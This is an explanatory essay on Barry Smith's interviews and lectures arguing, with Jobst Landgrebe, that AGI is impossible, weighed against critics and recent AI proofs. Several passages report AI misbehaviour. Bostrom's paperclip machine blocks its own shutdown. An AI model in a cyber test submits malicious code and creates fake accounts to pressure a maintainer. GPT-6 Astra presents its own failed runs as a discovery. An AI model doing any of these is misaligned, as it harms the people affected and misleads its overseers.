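# Barry Smith's interviews, podcasts and public lectures on AI

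## Who Barry Smith is and what he argues in public

Barry Smith (born 1952) is an English-born philosopher at the University at Buffalo, known mainly for his work on ontology and its uses in science. Since 2022 he has also argued, in interviews, podcasts, lectures and debates, that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as intelligent as humans. He usually makes the case alongside Jobst Landgrebe, a German physician, biochemist and AI entrepreneur, and the two set it out at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). He is not Barry C. Smith, the London philosopher who writes about taste and wine.

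Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what kinds of things exist. Applied ontologists list and define the categories in a body of data and state how they relate, so that people and computers in different institutions read the same record in the same way. Smith gave an example in *Commercializing Ontology* (2026), an interview on the American Philosophical Association's APA Blog. Clinical trials should record pain, sleep, anxiety and depression in the same way, but research groups submitted their own competing lists of measures, which defeated the purpose of having common ones.

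Smith is the lead developer of Basic Formal Ontology, a set of general categories under which specialists in any field can place their own terms. For instance, it separates things that persist through time, such as molecules, from processes that unfold in time, such as protein folding. The International Organization for Standardization published it as a standard in 2021, and more than 450 development groups use it, according to APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*. His doubts about AI fit this work. In the 2026 interview he said that statistical systems can produce useful output without specifying what kinds of entities exist in a field or which inferences are justified, so somebody has to supply that explicitly.

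Landgrebe came to the subject from medicine and business. He holds an M.D. and a Ph.D. in biochemistry, and his grandfather was the phenomenologist Ludwig Landgrebe, according to a review of the book by Simon (2023), a philosopher in Montreal. Landgrebe's Cologne company, Cognotekt, has supplied AI systems for insurance claims, property management and medical billing since 2013. Before the book, he and Smith wrote *Making AI meaningful again* (2019) and *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). In spring 2023 they taught a course in Lugano, *Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence 2023*, drawn largely from the book.

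### The argument

The case turns on what mathematics can do with a complex system, meaning a system such as a brain or a society whose many interacting parts and rules of interaction change over time. A mathematical model is a set of equations or an algorithm that describes or predicts how a system behaves. Emulation means reproducing in a machine what another system can do, whether or not the machine copies the inner workings. In these terms, the argument that Landgrebe and Smith give in their foreword runs as follows:

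1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
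6. So nobody can emulate them in software, and AGI is impossible.

The publisher's summary shortens this to two premises, steps 5 and 4. Much of the criticism is of the steps it leaves out. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He thinks that AGI research aims at something that functions as well as a brain, and that an imperfect version might be good enough. He argues that human drivers have accidents too, so self-driving cars should be judged by their total number of serious accidents, which need not be zero. Landgrebe and Smith answered that perfection plays no part in their argument. They said that nobody understands how even a foraging parrot manages a new situation, so nobody knows how to emulate it at any level of exactness.

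Simon raises an objection that the parrot example does not answer. Meteorologists may never predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will make landfall, yet they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AGI need not copy any actual person. It only has to have human-level intelligence, and our ignorance of how brains produce intelligence does not prove that nothing else can.

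The argument therefore depends mainly on step 4, and on the open world in which an AGI would have to act. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. They list seven properties of complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts over time, and its parts interact differently depending on what they are. Several physical forces act in it at once. An energy source keeps it from settling into equilibrium, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences in its starting state grow into large ones. The seventh property is non-ergodicity, on which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base the formal part of their newest restatement, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

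A process is ergodic when the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Landgrebe and Smith show how the two averages can differ with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across a large crowd of players, the average grows by 5 per cent a round, since $\frac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05$. But a single player who keeps going has a typical growth factor of $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$, a loss of about 5 per cent a round, so almost every player's money shrinks towards zero.

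Machine learning runs into the same trouble, on their account. Training adjusts a model until its average error on $n$ past examples is small:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}$$

Here $e_1$ is the distance between the model's output for the first example and the right answer, $e_2$ is the same distance for the second example, and so on. A small average error guarantees good results later only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this guarantee always fails for human behaviour and its surroundings, because these never have a fixed distribution.

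This argument supports a weaker conclusion than Landgrebe and Smith need. The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model, as the two sums above show, and they themselves warn that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack that kind of regularity. A model may also do well on unfamiliar cases without a theorem guaranteeing it, and its performance on them can be measured.

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible": what today's technology cannot do, what the laws of physics forbid, and what mathematics rules out in advance. They say they chiefly mean the third. One of their examples is the theorem that no general procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Rapaport mainly objects that they offer no such proof about brains, and show at most a practical impossibility given current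 mathematics.

By October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith had moved some way towards his position, whether or not they would say so. They now write that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions, which for a brain would include the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles. They call this "in-practice unobtainability". It may well be true of a particle-by-particle simulation, but it is a claim about what people can find out, and it is hard to see how it could be as certain as a theorem.

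### What the argument leaves room for

Landgrebe and Smith do not object to narrow AI, systems built for a specific task such as playing chess or recognising images. In the foreword they call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI that are achievable, and one of them makes his living from it. They praise AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat human players at Go, as a stunning achievement within a closed game with fixed rules.

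Landgrebe and Smith also class large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as narrow. These models are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Landgrebe and Smith argue that such a model can respond only to prompts that fall within its training material, while general intelligence copes with new situations. This matters for testing their thesis, because a system could handle an enormous range of tasks and still count as narrow in their sense.

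Landgrebe and Smith argue that the singularity, a supposed runaway growth in machine intelligence beyond human control, is impossible because AGI is impossible. They reason that a machine would at first need human help to build a successor smarter than itself. It would have to persuade people to help, in pursuit of highly complex goals, and only an AGI could do that. They add that machines cannot have a will, meaning intentions and goals of their own. In their view, more speed or memory would not change any of this, because every AI program has to be Turing-computable, meaning that a computer could work it out by a step-by-step procedure.

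Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Their main extensions include applying it to large language models and adding a treatment of practical skill, which is knowing how to do something, such as riding a bicycle, as opposed to knowing that something is the case. In the 2026 paper they go further and claim that no training data for this kind of intelligence could ever exist. This is a bold claim, because engineers already train robots on recordings of human movement, so it has to mean that the recordings miss what matters.

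The third addition is a chapter on the limits of physics. It responds to the objection that a computer could simulate brains because they obey physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey physical laws, but argue that physicists have only very incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings.

### How the case reached the public

The University at Buffalo announced the first edition of the book on 22 August 2022 in a press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. The blurb for the new edition, reproduced on Landgrebe and Smith's page for the book, wrongly dates the first edition to the same week as ChatGPT.

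The release is a fair sample of how the argument is publicized. The university's writer reported the authors as saying that no engineer could build a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. The book's claim is about *general* cognitive performance at the level of a crow, and the omission of "general" matters because machines already outperform crows at particular tasks, such as chess. Smith told the university that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than Newton and Leibniz's invention of the calculus, and said, "We are not holding our breath."

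Taken alone, that describes something very unlikely. In the foreword, Landgrebe and Smith say that such a revolution is impossible too, but the reasons they give there are that Feynman and Heisenberg had given up hope of one and that nobody has a proposal in sight. Landgrebe argued similarly in the release, citing mathematicians and physicists who see no prospect of one. Smith also dismissed the best outputs of GPT-3, a text generator from 2020, as "clever parlor tricks" because they came mixed with embarrassing errors. Later models are far better than GPT-3, so that remark has held up less well than the mathematical argument.

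The best guide to Smith's appearances is a pair of lists kept by the National Center for Ontological Research, which he directs. The longer-running one, NCOR Wiki's *Interviews and podcasts on "Why Machines Will Never Rule the World"*, has about thirty entries from August 2022 to December 2025. The university talks are concentrated near the start and include a conversation with the systems engineer Oliver Gao at Cornell on 2 September 2022, a lecture at Buffalo on 20 September, and a talk to a philosophy and AI research group in Zurich on 15 October.

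The other hosts vary widely. Charlie Taben interviewed Smith and Landgrebe for the American Philosophical Association, and the philosophy podcast Brain in a Vat did so later, in 2024. They also spoke to the technology website Digital Trends and appeared in Data Skeptic's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Paolo Sironi interviewed them for a finance programme, The Bankers' Bookshelf's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and the Reverend Jamie Franklin talked to them about AI and faith on Irreverend. They appeared on political programmes too, including Richard Hanania's podcast and UK Column's *Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith* (2025). Aporia's *Debate* and a conversation with Adam Haman followed in late 2025. Kinsella (2025) transcribed part of the Haman conversation in *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*.

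Hosts steered the subject towards their own interests. UK Column's description is almost entirely about Smith's ontology work for American federal and intelligence agencies. In *Will Machines Rule the World?*, its notice for an October 2022 webinar, the National Association of Scholars promised an argument that AGI is *logically* impossible, a stronger claim than any in the 2026 paper. The Bankers' Bookshelf notes are useful because they separate the speakers' topics. Landgrebe discusses AI's failure to solve novel problems, and Smith discusses the distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

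That separation is useful because a fair number of the entries do not feature Smith. Landgrebe is the only named guest on the Two Stewards podcast and on three RCR programmes in 2025. The second list, NCOR Wiki's *WhyMachines*, adds Landgrebe's solo interviews with Geopolitics & Empire and Parallel Mike, among others. Smith alone spoke to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore in 2024 and to the Fidias podcast for its 72-minute episode *Why AI Will Never Rule the World* (2023). In the Machine Learning Street Talk entry, the computer scientist Walid Saba reviews the book, and neither Smith nor Landgrebe is a guest.

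Mind Matters, an outlet of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, covered the book in writing. Its *Computer Takeover Won't Happen, Say a Scientist and Philosopher* (2022) consists mostly of endorsements and the publisher's abstract, along with an announcement of the National Association of Scholars webinar. The research centre files this piece and another from May 2023 under reviews, and neither of its lists includes a Mind Matters podcast with Smith. The outlet does produce a podcast, which airs arguments like the one in Intelligent Design the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), where a philosopher defends the soul on the ground that material machines cannot replicate the immaterial side of human agency. Smith and Landgrebe reach a similar conclusion about machines from the opposite starting point. They call their position a version of strict materialism, on which the mind is entirely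 physical.

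## Interviews of 2022 and 2023: modelling the brain and machines without a will

A month after the University at Buffalo announced the book, the journalist Luke Dormehl interviewed both authors for the technology website Digital Trends. His article, *Why AI Will Never Rule the World*, came out on 25 September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release. It attributes each answer by name, so readers can tell which parts of the case are Smith's.

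Dormehl began by asking how they came to the subject. Landgrebe said that as a young scientist he had noticed that mathematical methods did not fit biological data well, and that he met the same problem again when he built AI systems for business. When customers asked him for chatbots, he told them that these "won't work", because nobody could model that type of system properly. Smith said he had vaguely sensed similar problems but had never thought them through. The two then wrote a paper on why neural networks fail at modelling language, and expanded it into the book.

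Chatbots now run on neural networks and work by any ordinary commercial standard, but Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their minds. In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on their book. In her introduction, *In Our Own Image* (2024), Janna Hastings treated the launch of ChatGPT as a major step. Landgrebe and Smith replied that nothing had really changed, and that a chatbot can react to a user but cannot keep up a conversation that meets a person's deeper psychological needs. That is a far harder test than the one Landgrebe's customers presumably had in mind. He turned those customers down because nobody had the necessary model, which is also the book's argument that AGI is impossible. Engineers have since built useful chatbots without that model.

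Dormehl then asked whether people could replicate the brain artificially if they understood it in enough detail. Landgrebe conceded that with a perfect understanding of how each molecule works, "we could probably replicate it" by putting everything into equations and running them on a computer. But he objected that nobody can write the equations. Biologists do not fully understand even the most primitive bacterial cell, he said, let alone billions of connected neurons. He also called "neural network" a misnomer, saying that the artificial kind has nothing to do with how brains work.

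Smith answered that much of what matters in the brain happens at a scale too fine for any existing imaging equipment, and that people "probably never will" have equipment that captures it. As a result, he said, nobody knows what produces consciousness. He would put that question aside, along with others he considers permanently unsolvable.

Speaking to Dormehl, Landgrebe located the barrier in what people can write down, and Smith located it in what they can see. Neither claimed that brains do something no computation could match. Their position was already close to the "in-practice unobtainability" of their 2026 paper. It also explains why Smith said "probably", since he was making a forecast about microscopes rather than stating a theorem.

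### The $10 billion contract

Dormehl asked what would happen if everyone accepted the book. Landgrebe predicted better applied mathematics, because people would look for problems that mathematics can solve, as Einstein did with Brownian motion. Smith thought the message was already getting through, since people kept paying for AI projects that failed. He thought the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had given a famous contractor "something like $10 billion", though he could not remember the exact sum, and had cancelled the contract after getting nothing out of it. According to an editor's note in the article, the Pentagon had merged the centre into a larger office that June, but the note does not confirm Smith's account.

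Smith was probably half-remembering the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, known as JEDI. He named no contract, so this is a guess, but the sum, the famous contractor and the cancellation all fit. But JEDI had a different purpose, which was to supply commercial cloud computing for the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. The Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft in 2019 and cancelled it in July 2021, after several years of disputes with technology companies. Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that the Pentagon planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon instead.

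The $10 billion was the contract's potential value. The original award was for $1 million, and Amazon had challenged it in court, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon cancels disputed JEDI cloud contract with Microsoft* (2021). If Smith meant JEDI, the Pentagon did not lose $10 billion on AI, and the story is not evidence that AI projects fail.

### From "cannot model" to "cannot emulate"

At the end of the interview, Dormehl asked for the book's single most compelling argument. Smith answered that every AI system is mathematical in nature, and that we cannot model consciousness, will or intelligence mathematically, so machines cannot emulate them. He concluded that machines will never become intelligent, let alone superintelligent.

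Smith's argument depends on the second sentence, which moves from a claim about people ("we cannot model") to a claim about every machine that anyone might ever build ("machines cannot emulate"). That step requires the further premise that a machine can do only what its builders have first captured in a mathematical model. The book's foreword states a premise of this kind, but Smith did not defend it to Dormehl.

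Rapaport attacks the argument at this point by distinguishing an "Epistemic Cannot", that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, from a "Logical Cannot", that no mathematics ever could. In his view the book asserts the second but gives evidence only for the first. He cites its hedges, such as the statement that nobody can model the central nervous system using "any existing form of mathematics". He also points to an apparent slip in the book's list of three types of logic that a computer can handle. He names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's own university had worked on for some 40 years. He suggests that if the survey of logics is incomplete, the survey of possible models may be too.

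Even a proof of the Logical Cannot would leave a gap, because there is more than one way to reproduce what a brain does. Suppose a function $f$ describes how a person responds to each situation. Rapaport says a machine simulates the person if it computes $f$ by any method, and emulates the person only if it also computes $f$ in the same way, perhaps down to the same algorithm. Two programs, for example, can sort a list into the same order by different procedures. Rapaport thinks AGI needs only simulation, since human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

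The book's definition of emulation supports his argument more than he acknowledges, because it also does not specify a method. Landgrebe and Smith would therefore have to show both that nobody can write the brain's equations and that nothing else produces the behaviour.

In the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith answered Rapaport that the restriction is not a technical one. They argued that human mathematical ability can describe and predict regularities but not irregularities, and that the reason is almost certainly biological. Landgrebe had similarly told Dormehl that the structure of our brain allows only limited models of nature. This answers the suggestion that some future mathematics might succeed, because the same kind of brain would have to invent it. But it also makes their claim a hypothesis about the mathematical talent of one species. That hypothesis might be true, but nobody has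 proved it, whereas the halting problem has been proved unsolvable for any computer program.

Their reply to two other contributors in the symposium also makes the key step harder to defend. They had maintained that engineers can build a device to a specification only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. A few pages later, in the reply, they wrote that the testing of machines need not be mathematical, and gave the braking of car and aeroplane tyres as a case with no mathematical model. Yet manufacturers make tyres that brake reliably, and know this from testing them. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a tyre does one job under limited conditions, and that its makers understand a lot about rubber. The dispute would then be about how much understanding is enough, which is the question Rapaport wanted them to address.

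### Chaos and changing statistics

Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, interviewed Landgrebe and Smith on the CSPI Podcast on 30 January 2023. *Why the Singularity Might Never Come* (2023) lists among its subjects chaos theory, the limits of mathematical modelling, and our tendency to overestimate human intelligence and underestimate evolution. According to the episode description, the two guests think a dominant superintelligence is impossible "for all practical purposes". The book makes the stronger claim that it is mathematically impossible.

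A standard example of chaos, in which small differences at the start grow large, takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies one rule:

$$x \;\to\; 4x(1-x)$$

The growth of errors is easy to see after a change of variable. Write $x = \sin^2(\pi\theta)$. Then

$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2(\pi\theta)\cos^2(\pi\theta) = \sin^2(2\pi\theta),$$

so each step simply doubles $\theta$, and doubles any error in it. An error of one millionth becomes about one thousandth after 10 steps. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of $2^{20}$, roughly a million, and is as large as the whole range of possible values. From then on the forecast is worthless. Better measurement hardly helps: knowing the starting point a thousand times more accurately buys only ten more steps.

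A simulation that starts from the wrong point still gets the long-run pattern right. For almost any starting value, $x$ spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1 and about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55, and it averages 0.5. The simulation is useless for predicting step 50, but it imitates the system very well. An AGI would need only that kind of imitation, which is the point Simon made about hurricanes.

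Chaos alone is therefore not enough for the argument, and Landgrebe and Smith add that brains are also non-ergodic. The rule above is ergodic, so one long run gives the same averages as many parallel ones. In a non-ergodic system, averaging over space and time loses information, according to a passage of the book that Rapaport quotes. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that past statistics do not determine how a brain will behave in future.

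The same example illustrates their worry. Suppose the 4 in the rule drops to 3.2 halfway through. The number soon settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and no longer comes near 0.1. A simulation fitted to the earlier record would still spend a fifth of its time below 0.1. If brains keep changing their own rules in this way, a good statistical imitation of their past behaviour may be a poor guide to their future behaviour.

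But in that example prediction fails because the rule changes, which is a different property from non-ergodicity. Suppose someone picks at random between two bent coins, one of which lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and then tosses only that coin for ever. The average over this single run is 0.9 or 0.1, while the average over many people doing the same is 0.5, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a few dozen tosses are enough to tell which coin it is, and from then on the past record predicts the odds very well. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that the rules of human behaviour change in ways that no machine could learn as it went along.

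Rapaport asks why an AI could not act on an incomplete model of the world, since people also have only past experience to go on and they manage. Landgrebe and Smith reply that humans evolved among complex systems, and are complex systems themselves, while every machine is a logic system. That is a real difference between people and computers on their definitions, but they have not shown that acting successfully on an incomplete model depends on it. Rapaport also asks what turbulence, an example the book uses often, has to do with thinking. They answer that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of it and that electric currents spread through the brain in a similar way. This is a good reason to think that nobody will predict a brain's activity in detail, but it does little to show whether something else could do a brain's work.

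Smith put the worry about statistics more simply at a seminar in Lugano in March 2023, held by the Institute of Philosophical Studies at the city's Faculty of Theology. According to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), he explained that the data used to train an AI system must vary about as much as the data it will process in use. He argued that nobody can assemble such a training set for the human mind or for language. The philosopher Tim Crane, Emma Tieffenbach and Stefan Wolf also took part, but the university's account includes none of their comments.

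In the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith backed this up by counting. They wrote that after a few exchanges, there are more ways a conversation could have gone than there are stars in the galaxy. The arithmetic is sound, since with only 1,000 plausible remarks at each turn, four turns allow $1000^4$, or a trillion, different conversations. But Go has vastly more possible games than that, and AlphaGo, which Landgrebe and Smith admire, plays well in positions that nobody has ever seen. They would say that Go has fixed rules. Their objection is then once more about changing rules, and the number of possible conversations does not add much to it.

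USI's account, like the book, compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport thinks the comparison fails because well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, while no comparable law rules out AGI. The account also says that people can build predictive models of complex systems if the predictions are either general or limited in time. It gives the example of weather forecasts, which are detailed for the next few days and vague after that. This qualification makes the claim much weaker than Smith's "we cannot model" in the Digital Trends interview. A machine that checked its surroundings and revised its plans every few seconds might need only short-term or general forecasts.

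### No will, no evil will

The book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and Dormehl asked which fear this referred to. Smith said that he and Landgrebe were responding to writing about the singularity, and named Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers and Elon Musk. His main argument against this literature is that a machine that cannot have a will cannot have an evil will. "Without an evil will, there's nothing to be afraid ..." he said. He acknowledged that people can still fear machines as they fear guns, but said the evil then belongs to whoever builds, programs or manages the machine.

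Landgrebe answered the next question, about why the singularity fascinates people. He thought elites who no longer believe in God want to become creators themselves, and he blamed a narcissistic culture. He added that this explanation is not in the book. It is a guess about why people believe in the singularity, and has no bearing on whether that belief is true.

The first premise of Smith's argument is that machines cannot have a will. He told Dormehl that humans certainly have one, though nobody knows whether it is free, since that depends on the physics of the brain. He said that computers, as far as the available evidence goes, cannot have one. That qualification is reasonable, but it fits badly with his absolute conclusion. If no instrument can reach the level at which the will works, it is hard to be sure what else could produce one.

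Even if Smith is right that no machine will ever have a will, Bostrom argues that harm does not require malice. A machine that effectively pursues a badly chosen goal can do great damage because the goal leaves out things that people care about. In his best-known illustration, a very capable machine told to make as many paper clips as possible uses up everything within reach, including people, as raw material. It also prevents anyone from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paper clips. The example requires only a system that selects actions by how well they serve a target, and a chess program already does that without having, in Smith's sense, any will to win.

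Simon made a related point in the symposium, suggesting that computers with imperfect models of the world might still outperform humans at tasks that bring power. Landgrebe and Smith answered that seeking power requires a will, which computers can never have. Their answer does not address Bostrom's case, in which the machine gathers resources because they are useful for the job it was given.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that an AI model in a July cybersecurity test had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Smith could reply that people were responsible throughout, since AISI's *Incident Report* makes clear that they set the task, left the model connected to the open internet and switched off filters meant to prevent misuse. He could add that the model had no intentions of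 its own and was only carrying out an assignment.

All of that may be right, and it would support his claim that the AI is not evil, but not the claim that there is nothing to fear except people with evil ends. The testers were trying to make AI safer, and nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. Smith's comparison with guns therefore needs a second category, for accidents. Rapaport gives more everyday cases of the same kind, such as systems that pick up biases from their training data and whose workings nobody can inspect.

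A lack of ability would limit the damage from such accidents, but to claim that limit Smith has to fall back on the argument that AGI is impossible. If machines can never cope with the open world, a badly chosen goal will do limited harm. But a machine may not need to match humans in every respect to be dangerous. Rapaport remarks that an AGI that failed to understand a pun might still rule the world.

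## The 2024 Turin lecture and the question of machine creativity

On 15 April 2024, Smith gave a public lecture in Turin called "AI, Politics, and Complex Systems: Don't Hope to Get Rid of Human Creativity". The Bruno Leoni Institute, an Italian free-market think tank, hosted the lecture, which it names after the economist Sergio Ricossa. The event was fully booked and had a waiting list, according to the venue's notice, OGR Torino's *AI, Politics, and Complex Systems* (2024). Smith spoke in English, with simultaneous translation.

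Part of the evening was a conversation in which a digital avatar of Smith asked him questions. A generative AI had written the questions, according to *L’intelligenza artificiale non dominerà il mondo* (Soldavini, 2024), an interview with Smith for the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The writer quoted in University at Buffalo's *Barry Smith* was impressed by the avatar's physical resemblance to Smith and slightly less by its way of speaking.

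"Every single aspect of AI is a product of human creativity," Smith said, and he added that this would always be so. He said AI is just a machine that works with mathematics, and that it cannot think or want, or change unless a human tells it how.

The remark about creativity is undisputed if it means only that people designed the chips, wrote the learning algorithms and produced most of the text that the models learn from. But that does not entitle them to credit for whatever a model produces, just as a teacher does not get the credit for a former pupil's theorems. To support the subtitle of his lecture, Smith needs the stronger claim that any new ideas in a machine's output also come from people.

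The remark about change is wrong if taken literally. Training sets billions of parameters to values that no human picked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a method that goes further, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model uses its previous mistakes to train itself.

People invented that method, though, and Owen and Bye tested whether AI could have invented it. They asked recent models that had never seen the method to find a new training technique that worked as well. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and the best of them achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. This is an early result about one technique, but it supports a weaker version of Smith's claim, that people still have better ideas than AI about how machines should learn.

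### The Chinese Room and a live poem

Smith returned to the theme in November 2024, in a conference keynote, *Human vs. AI creativity* (Ciencias Cognitivas, 2024), and in *Will Machines Rule the World?*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Brain in Vat. The episode opens with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer does.

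A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still would not understand a word. Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded the theory of computation, had taken a different approach. In Philosophy Talk's *Alan Turing and the Limits of Computation*, Josh Landy explains that we decide other people have minds by talking to them, so we should decide the same about a machine that talks sensibly and surprises us.

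The Chinese Room argument fits awkwardly with Smith's position. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect and asks whether anything inside understands them. Smith and Landgrebe deny that a machine could give such answers in open-ended conversation, so on their view nobody could write the rulebook. Someone could agree with Searle and still expect machines to outperform people at every task, including writing poetry.

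The podcast's show notes list a "Live Experiment: AI Poetry" at 39 minutes, followed about three and a half minutes later by a segment on AI's impressive achievements. They do not include the poem or anyone's opinion of it. One poem could not have settled much anyway, because a fair test would need many poems and judges who did not know which ones a machine had written.

### New proofs from machines

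Mathematics is a better test of creativity than poetry, because people can check whether a proof is correct and whether anyone had found it before. AI has produced several new, correct proofs since Smith spoke in Turin. One of them concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that computers perform constantly.

Suppose the grids double in width. With the schoolbook method, the work grows eightfold. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications of half-sized blocks in place of eight. Applying the trick again to each block, and so on down, gives a total for $n$-by-$n$ grids of about

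$$7^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the lowest power of $n$ that the number of steps for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that $\omega$, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. Doubling the width of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about $2^{9/4} \approx 4.76$, and no method can improve on that growth rate as the matrices get larger. Maier (2026) describes how the result was published in two halves in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI published the upper bound, that 9/4 is achievable, in October.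 Several mathematicians soon re-proved or extended it, and Shpilka (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

The November paper added the lower bound, proving that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used repeatedly to compress a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster algorithm cannot exist. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

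How much of this is creative? The model cannot have got the answer by repeating expert opinion, since many experts believed something else. The same is true of an older question, how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long thought that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, but OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that an AI found better ones.

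The matrix paper contained a result that nobody had requested. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the model proved, as an intermediate step, a new kind of lower bound on the circuits needed to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine only does what people tell it, although people had to recognise why the step mattered.

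These proofs also draw on human work. The October result uses a theory that Strassen developed. Another OpenAI proof, about quantum games, started from a paper by Henry Yuen. Yuen thinks the proof goes further than his paper by using tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew already, but in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he also describes "a leap of intuition" in the model's reasoning. Most human mathematics is also a mixture of known methods and intuition.

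People sometimes dispute how much humans contributed to a machine's result. After OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, Scientific American reported the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's allegation that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

Smith could reply that mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules, so all of this is narrow AI. That fits his use of the term, but it does not defend the claim about creativity. If finding the 9/4 proof took creativity, a narrow system can be creative, and if it took none, it is unclear what ability mathematicians were using in the fifty years they spent looking for an answer. Smith could also say that creativity requires a will, but then no output, however original, could count as evidence against him.

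The proofs also bear on the argument that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith had told Rapaport that no future mathematics will capture the brain, because human mathematical talent has biological limits. Engineers no longer have to rely on human talent alone, which removes one reason for thinking that there will never be mathematics beyond human reach. The proofs are not yet evidence of such mathematics, because people have so far been able to follow and re-prove much of what the machines found.

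### Research without a proof checker

AI models seem to do worse when the work has no clear test of success. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

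*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye found that AI could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble designing experiments that would work.

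A proof checker catches a wrong step in a formal proof, but no similar check detects when a model's research idea is stale or its experiment measured the wrong thing. This fits Smith's contrast between closed systems and the open world fairly well, and it is probably the best recent evidence for his view.

But it is evidence of a gap, and the gap is narrowing. The best average score rose from 65 per cent in the October report to 82 per cent in the November one. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. Nothing in these results suggests a limit to the improvement.

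### Fear, morals and enthusiasm

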